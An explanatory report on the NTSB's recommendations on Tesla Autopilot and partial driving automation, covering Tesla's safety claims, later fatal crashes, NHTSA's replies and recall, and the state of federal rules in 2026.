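Sumwalt's complaint that Tesla had ignored the board was partly right. Five of the six carmakers had answered H-17-42 with steps they were taking to monitor drivers, and Tesla had sent no official reply. Five had also answered H-17-41. Tesla had not formally replied to that one either, but it had told investigators during the Mountain View inquiry that limits on where a system operates do not apply to Level 2, because the driver decides where to use it. Sumwalt had reported this to the Senate himself three months earlier, and by 2020 the board had rejected Tesla's position.

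According to the captions, an NTSB staff member told the meeting that Tesla's new software alerted drivers sooner when the car lost track of the lane lines while their hands were off the wheel, and that it was better at detecting gore areas like the one Huang's car had entered. The staff member welcomed both changes but said that fixing problems after people die is not a good approach to highway safety.

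### Tesla's defense

Tesla argued that the driver decides where to use the system, as with cruise control, because Level 2 by definition leaves the driver in charge throughout. NHTSA's 2016 policy gave this argument some support by applying the idea of an operational design domain mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The board answered that Level 2 systems need firm boundaries just as much, because they have more limitations than the higher levels. Tesla's own software also weakened the argument, since it already overruled the driver about speed on some roads. The comparison with cruise control is also imperfect, because someone using cruise control must still steer and so has to keep looking at the road.

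Tesla could also point to its warnings. Brown's manual had a ten-page section on driver assistance, with 16 warnings and four cautions, and the car warned him repeatedly. The board accepted that both drivers had been inattentive. But when a board member asked in 2020 whether people heed such warnings, staff replied that ignorance had not really been the problem in the four Tesla crashes under review. That answer is hard to reconcile with the board's 2017 finding that Brown's use of Autopilot showed a lack of understanding of its limits. If the staff were right, clearer manuals would have done little, which strengthens the case for building limits into the car.

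Musk's main argument was that Autopilot saves lives. In its statement of April 12, 2018, Tesla counted one death per 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware, against one per 86 million miles for all American vehicles, and concluded that its drivers were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. It also said NHTSA had found that an early version of Autopilot led to 40 percent fewer crashes. In 2022 Musk said that once autonomy reduces deaths, a company has "a moral obligation to deploy it" even though it will be sued, since the people it saves never know they were saved.

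The 3.7 figure cannot support that conclusion. It covers every mile driven in a car with the hardware, including miles when Autopilot was off, and compares fairly new, expensive cars with everything else on the road. Tesla's comparisons are also flawed, Siddiqui notes, because Autopilot was meant for highways, where driving is simpler. The board had asked in 2017 for carmakers to report crashes and miles driven with such systems switched on, because nobody could work out the systems' effect without those numbers.

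Even an accurate figure would not settle the dispute with Sumwalt, because he was asking Tesla to add safeguards, not to withdraw Autopilot. Musk's argument counts against the safeguards only if an inattentive driver, on a road Autopilot was not designed for, is still safer using it than steering for himself. In that case, every restriction would lead to more deaths. Tesla's figures did not include that comparison.

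### Later crashes and studies

In March 2019, 18 months after the board issued H-17-41, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot approached a tractor-trailer that had pulled out of a private driveway in Delray Beach, Florida, and slowed across the highway. Neither the driver nor the car took evasive action. The Tesla went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. Sumwalt told the Senate that the road, like the one at Williston, had cross traffic and was outside Autopilot's design domain. The crash is the strongest evidence for H-17-41, because a car that confined Autopilot to limited-access freeways would not have been steering itself on that road.

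In March 2026, Homendy described two studies from 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that partial automation did not lower crash rates and concluded that it was mainly a convenience. The finding covers partial automation in general, so it does not directly refute Tesla's numbers, but it does mean that such systems can't be presumed to save lives. By contrast, the institute had found in earlier work that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which are available in cars that don't steer themselves, together cut rear-end crashes by half.

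The other study, by the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed drivers as they got used to the safeguards in partly automated cars. The drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found intervals in which they could do something else. Brown seems to have done much the same in 2016. The result supports Sumwalt's view of torque but is also a problem for H-17-42, since drivers may learn to get around a better sensor too.

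Carmakers have largely moved toward monitoring drivers with cameras, and Tesla began using one inside the cabin for Autopilot in 2021. Cameras also have limits. NTSB staff said in 2020 that the affordable ones tracked head position rather than eye direction.

The two Ford crashes involved a system with both kinds of safeguard. Ford's hands-free mode works only on highways the company has approved, and a camera monitors the driver's face. On February 24, 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in that mode hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Eight days later, another Mach-E in that mode hit a Hyundai stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Three people died in the two crashes. In 2017, Hart had worried about vehicles stopped on fast roads, though he had imagined the automated car as the stopped one.

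The two crashes show that drivers can stop paying attention even when a carmaker limits the roads where its system works and monitors their faces. They can't show whether a camera works better or worse than a steering-wheel torque sensor, because nobody knows how many other crashes the camera prevented. Homendy raised impairment and speeding as well as distraction in connection with the crashes, and a camera that checks where a driver is facing may not detect that he is drunk. She told the meeting that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane centering because "I will get distracted."

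Complaints like Hart's about the name Autopilot continued after he left the board. Senator Maria Cantwell complained that Tesla marketed the system as autonomous when she questioned the industry at a hearing covered in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. Juries, unlike the NTSB, can assign fault. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, reached for a dropped phone and killed a woman standing beside the road. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

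## Whether the federal regulator should have set rules

Tesla could leave the NTSB's recommendations unanswered because the board cannot enforce them. NHTSA could have turned them into rules, and both chairs wanted it to do more than it did. Hart was thinking mainly of future driverless cars, while Sumwalt was thinking mainly of the partly automated cars already on sale. The board's 2017 report on the Williston crash included several recommendations for NHTSA as well as for carmakers.

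### Hart's case for one national standard

In his August 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, Hart said he wanted the federal government to set the failure limit he proposed for cars, because otherwise the states might set fifty different limits. Cars often cross state lines, and Brown, for example, lived in Ohio and died in Florida.

Hart also thought the federal government needed to address the ethical choices involved in programming driverless cars. In his example, a heavy truck is coming at a driverless car in the car's lane, and the car can either hit the truck and kill the car's occupant or swerve onto the sidewalk and kill pedestrians. Programmers have to decide in advance what the car will do, and Hart did not think each company should decide alone. He expected federal standards to help win the public's trust, too.

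The ethical dilemma has mattered less than he expected. At Williston, Mountain View and Tempe, each car failed to recognize what was in front of it or to respond in time, and no crash involved a choice between victims.

His worry about fifty different limits was better founded. James Owens, then the acting head of NHTSA, also disliked a patchwork. He told the Senate in November 2019 that a federal equipment standard applies uniformly. But NHTSA had not written one for automated driving, so states wrote their own rules for testing. At the same hearing, Sumwalt counted 29 states with some kind of policy and 21 with none. Arizona was one of the 29, but the board had found its supervision of Uber's testing insufficient.

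Sumwalt wanted the states to stay involved. His board asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage states to require a safety plan from each company before testing and have experts review it. This is compatible with Hart's position, since a state can decide who may test on its roads while the federal government decides how safe a finished car must be.

### Recommendation H-17-38

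In 2017 the board had asked six carmakers to confine their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, in recommendation H-17-38, to develop a way to verify that makers of Level 2 systems had built in such limits. Tesla would still define Autopilot's operational design domain, and NHTSA would check that the software enforced it.

NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method". It said it would use its existing authority if it found a trend of safety defects in a system's design or performance, or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. The board graded this "Open—Unacceptable Response". In written testimony to the Senate, Sumwalt called NHTSA's safety position "reactive, rather than proactive" and "misguided", and urged the agency to act immediately.

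Autopilot worked as Tesla had designed it, so a regulator that waited for a system to malfunction would not have helped Brown. To act, NHTSA would have had to conclude that the design itself was defective.

Sumwalt was less pointed in person. After questioning Owens about Level 1 and 2 automation, Senator Maria Cantwell asked Sumwalt what was wrong with having minimum safety standards now. He called it a good point and then talked about test plans for driverless cars, the subject of the previous day's board meeting. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked what he would do about Tesla's refusal to limit Autopilot, Sumwalt said that the NTSB could not force anybody to do anything but that Congress could step in.

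The board asked for more from the federal regulator at its February 2020 meeting on the Mountain View crash. According to CollisionWeek, the board identified seven safety issues, including insufficient federal oversight of partial automation. Sumwalt spoke of "scant oversight" by government regulators. Press reports attribute the phrase "hands-off", used at the same meeting, to Robert Molloy, the staff director for highway safety, not Sumwalt.

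The board repeated H-17-38 and made four new recommendations to NHTSA:

- H-20-1 asked it to expand its crash-avoidance tests to include common obstacles such as roadside safety hardware and crossing vehicles.
- H-20-2 asked it to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, and drivers' foreseeable misuse of it, posed an unreasonable risk.
- H-20-3 asked it to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring.
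- H-20-4 asked it to require monitoring that met those standards in every new passenger vehicle with Level 2 automation.

The regulator had turned the board down many times before. The printed record of the 2019 hearing lists the board's open recommendations to NHTSA, including more than two dozen with unacceptable responses. Some of these are requests from 1999 for stronger roofs and better emergency exits on buses.

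### Crash data and driverless test cars

Three of the NTSB's 2017 recommendations concerned data. The board asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, to define what investigators need to know about an automated system after a crash (H-17-37). It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars and make the data readily available to investigators (H-17-39). It also asked NHTSA to require carmakers to report incidents, crashes and the miles people drive with such systems switched on (H-17-40).

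In February 2019 NHTSA withdrew a proposal to make event data recorders compulsory, because 99.6 percent of new light vehicles in model year 2017 already had one that met its specifications. Sumwalt complained about what the recorders captured. The federal rule required only 15 items, and in the Tesla crashes the recorders did not show whether Autopilot was on, so investigators had to rely on Tesla's own data. In 2019 the board still graded NHTSA's responses to recommendations H-17-39 and H-17-40 acceptable, since the agency was discussing standards with SAE. But NHTSA wanted recording to stay voluntary until the industry agreed on what to record.

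NHTSA invited companies that tested driverless cars to publish a safety self-assessment covering twelve subjects. The Uber crash in Tempe led the board to also recommend that NHTSA make these reports compulsory (H-19-47) and evaluate them (H-19-48). Sumwalt told the Senate that only 16 companies out of perhaps 80 had submitted one, and that some of the reports looked like marketing brochures. Uber had submitted none before the crash. He suspected a "rush to the market" and did not expect manufacturers to judge their own plans objectively.

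He conceded that nobody yet had a standard "vision test" for an automated car. He proposed that NHTSA instead judge a company's safety plan as a whole, including how it would keep its test drivers attentive. This is a good answer to the objection that the technology was too young for standards, because a regulator can ask how a company supervises its employees before anyone knows how well its cars will drive.

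The reports are still voluntary. The NTSB writes on its page of automation recommendations that they have "a very limited benefit" because NHTSA does not evaluate them and many lack meaningful technical information.

### NHTSA's case for waiting

"If we establish standards too quickly, we run the risk of stymieing innovation," Owens told Cantwell. Developers were still improving their systems, and he wanted to let them compete while NHTSA did its research. A standard written in 2019 might have locked in that year's methods. If it had required a better steering-wheel sensor, for instance, carmakers might have had less reason to switch to cameras.

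Owens also denied that the lack of a standard left the public unprotected. In his prepared testimony, he described NHTSA's authority over defects as "broad and powerful". It covers any equipment that poses an unreasonable risk, whether or not a standard exists, and the manufacturer must repair the defect for free. NHTSA treats software like hardware, and a cybersecurity flaw had already led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Owens told senators that the agency might be able to act even against equipment that worked, if the public misunderstood it so badly that significant misuse followed.

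Senator Edward Markey tested this claim at the hearing. Drivers had posted videos showing that a water bottle or an orange wedged into a Tesla's steering wheel would make the car register a hand. Markey asked what NHTSA had told Tesla to do about it. Although NHTSA was relying on its power to pursue defects, Owens could not say whether it had raised the matter with the company. He promised that it would.

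NHTSA (2020) gave its fullest reply on H-17-38 in a June letter to Sumwalt, signed by Owens. The conditions in which a system is meant to work include speed, weather, light, traffic and road type. Level 2 systems differed widely, and carmakers could change them at any time with a software update. By law, a federal standard must be objective and practicable, and carmakers certify their own compliance. NHTSA judged that a standard fitting every system on the market would be extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible, to write.

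The letter also noted that a system limited to mapped public roads will not switch on at a test track, so inspectors cannot safely test its other limits there. NHTSA thought the whole project would be costly and unlikely to change the technology that carmakers offered. It asked the board to classify H-17-38 as "Closed – Reconsidered".

These difficulties are serious, but NHTSA was arguing against the most ambitious version of the request when it rejected "a single verification method" for all systems and all conditions. It could have started with the type of road, which Sumwalt had told the Senate that Level 2 systems could already identify. That check alone would have addressed the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach. The prediction that verification would change little is also hard to accept, because Tesla had told investigators that such limits did not apply to its system.

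H-17-38 had another weakness, which the letter did not mention. Carmakers define the conditions for which their systems are designed, so a company could pass the check by defining them more broadly, as Tesla might have done by rewriting its manual instead of its software.

The rest of NHTSA's answer depended on drivers, whom it expected to stay "fully and continuously engaged", but the board's investigations had shown that they often did not. On recommendation H-20-2, NHTSA said it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, and it asked the board to close that recommendation too. It promised further research on driver monitoring.

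### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA had investigated Autopilot after Brown's death and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened a new investigation in August 2021, fourteen months after the letter to Sumwalt. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with more warnings and controls to keep drivers attentive.

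NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), it had reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, which had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The NTSB had asked about foreseeable misuse four years earlier, in recommendation H-20-2, but NHTSA saw no need to investigate then. On the day it announced its findings, NHTSA said it would open an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

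Owens was right that NHTSA could force a change without a standard, even when the problem was misuse of a system that had not malfunctioned. But Tesla's recall came more than six years after the board first asked for safeguards, and after hundreds of crashes. A recall also binds only one manufacturer. When the NTSB reported on Ford's hands-free system in March 2026, NHTSA had three investigations of that system pending, David Shepardson of Reuters reported. A rule on driver monitoring would have applied to both Tesla and Ford, though nobody can know how soon NHTSA would have finished it or how well it would have worked.

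The regulator did more about crash data. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems and automated driving systems, which met part of NTSB recommendation H-17-40. The order did not require them to report the miles driven with a system on, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a system's crash rate per mile.

Companies can also keep some of what they report to NHTSA from the public. Under the June 2025 version of the order, they may claim confidentiality for the software version, the account of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The public data may therefore not show how often drivers use these systems on roads they weren't designed for, the problem behind H-17-38.

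### Federal rules at the end of 2026

Most of the new federal activity concerns cars without drivers. In June 2026 NHTSA moved to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The next month regulators cleared some robotaxis to run without steering wheels (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

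Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, recently said that final rules for vehicles without manual controls would come soon, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The agency has proposed changes to six safety standards, and the existing versions apply until it finalizes those changes. In September it opened an investigation into how Tesla could certify its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, without seeking an exemption. Tesla has continued to expand its robotaxi service.

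NHTSA is also developing its first standard for how well an automated system drives, in a project with an SAE industry group. Engineers test the car with movable dummy vehicles and pedestrians in realistic traffic, and pilot tests at intersections have begun. The standard is close to the single national one that Hart wanted, but it measures behavior in traffic instead of the likelihood of a failure. It is therefore better suited to his concern about situations that designers did not foresee, provided that the test writers anticipate those situations.

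Partial automation has no such standard, so Sumwalt's 2019 complaint about where federal effort was going still holds. In its March 2026 report on the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB cited an "overall lack of federal guidelines" for installing these systems in cars. It also found that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes involving their own systems, which limits how many crashes any reporting order can capture. The NTSB called for standardized performance requirements and greater oversight.

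Homendy told the meeting that insufficient federal oversight was "leading to catastrophic outcomes". She wanted the regulator to set minimum standards, test cars against them and print the results on the window sticker. Instead, she said, a car with no collision-prevention technology could earn five stars for safety. "We cannot take a hands-off approach to hands-free driving," she said in a statement quoted in AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

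Her causal claim is stronger than two crashes can support, especially since one driver was drunk. But the investigation did find problems that a rule could have changed. In Philadelphia the Ford was traveling at 72 mph where the limit was 45, and the board faulted Ford for letting drivers use the system at excessive speeds and switch off automatic emergency braking while using it.

Automatic emergency braking shows how long rulemaking can take when NHTSA waits for a technology to be proven. Homendy said the insurance institute found that the technology had benefits in 2017. NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 that gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit it to new cars. The agency has since moved to give them two more years, as it announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Most carmakers did not wait for the rule, which somewhat supports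 Owens's view that safety can improve without one.

Sumwalt had told Blumenthal that Congress could act. Members have introduced bills on automated vehicles since the Congress that began in 2015. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) was still listing options for Congress, including new instructions to NHTSA on how to evaluate the technology.

In an April 2026 letter to the Secretary of Transportation, the NTSB (2026) again called insufficient federal oversight of partial automation a safety issue. The last confirmed grade for recommendation H-17-38 is "Open—Unacceptable Response", which Sumwalt reported to the Senate in November 2019. The board changed the grades of some earlier recommendations in its 2026 report, so this one may have changed too.
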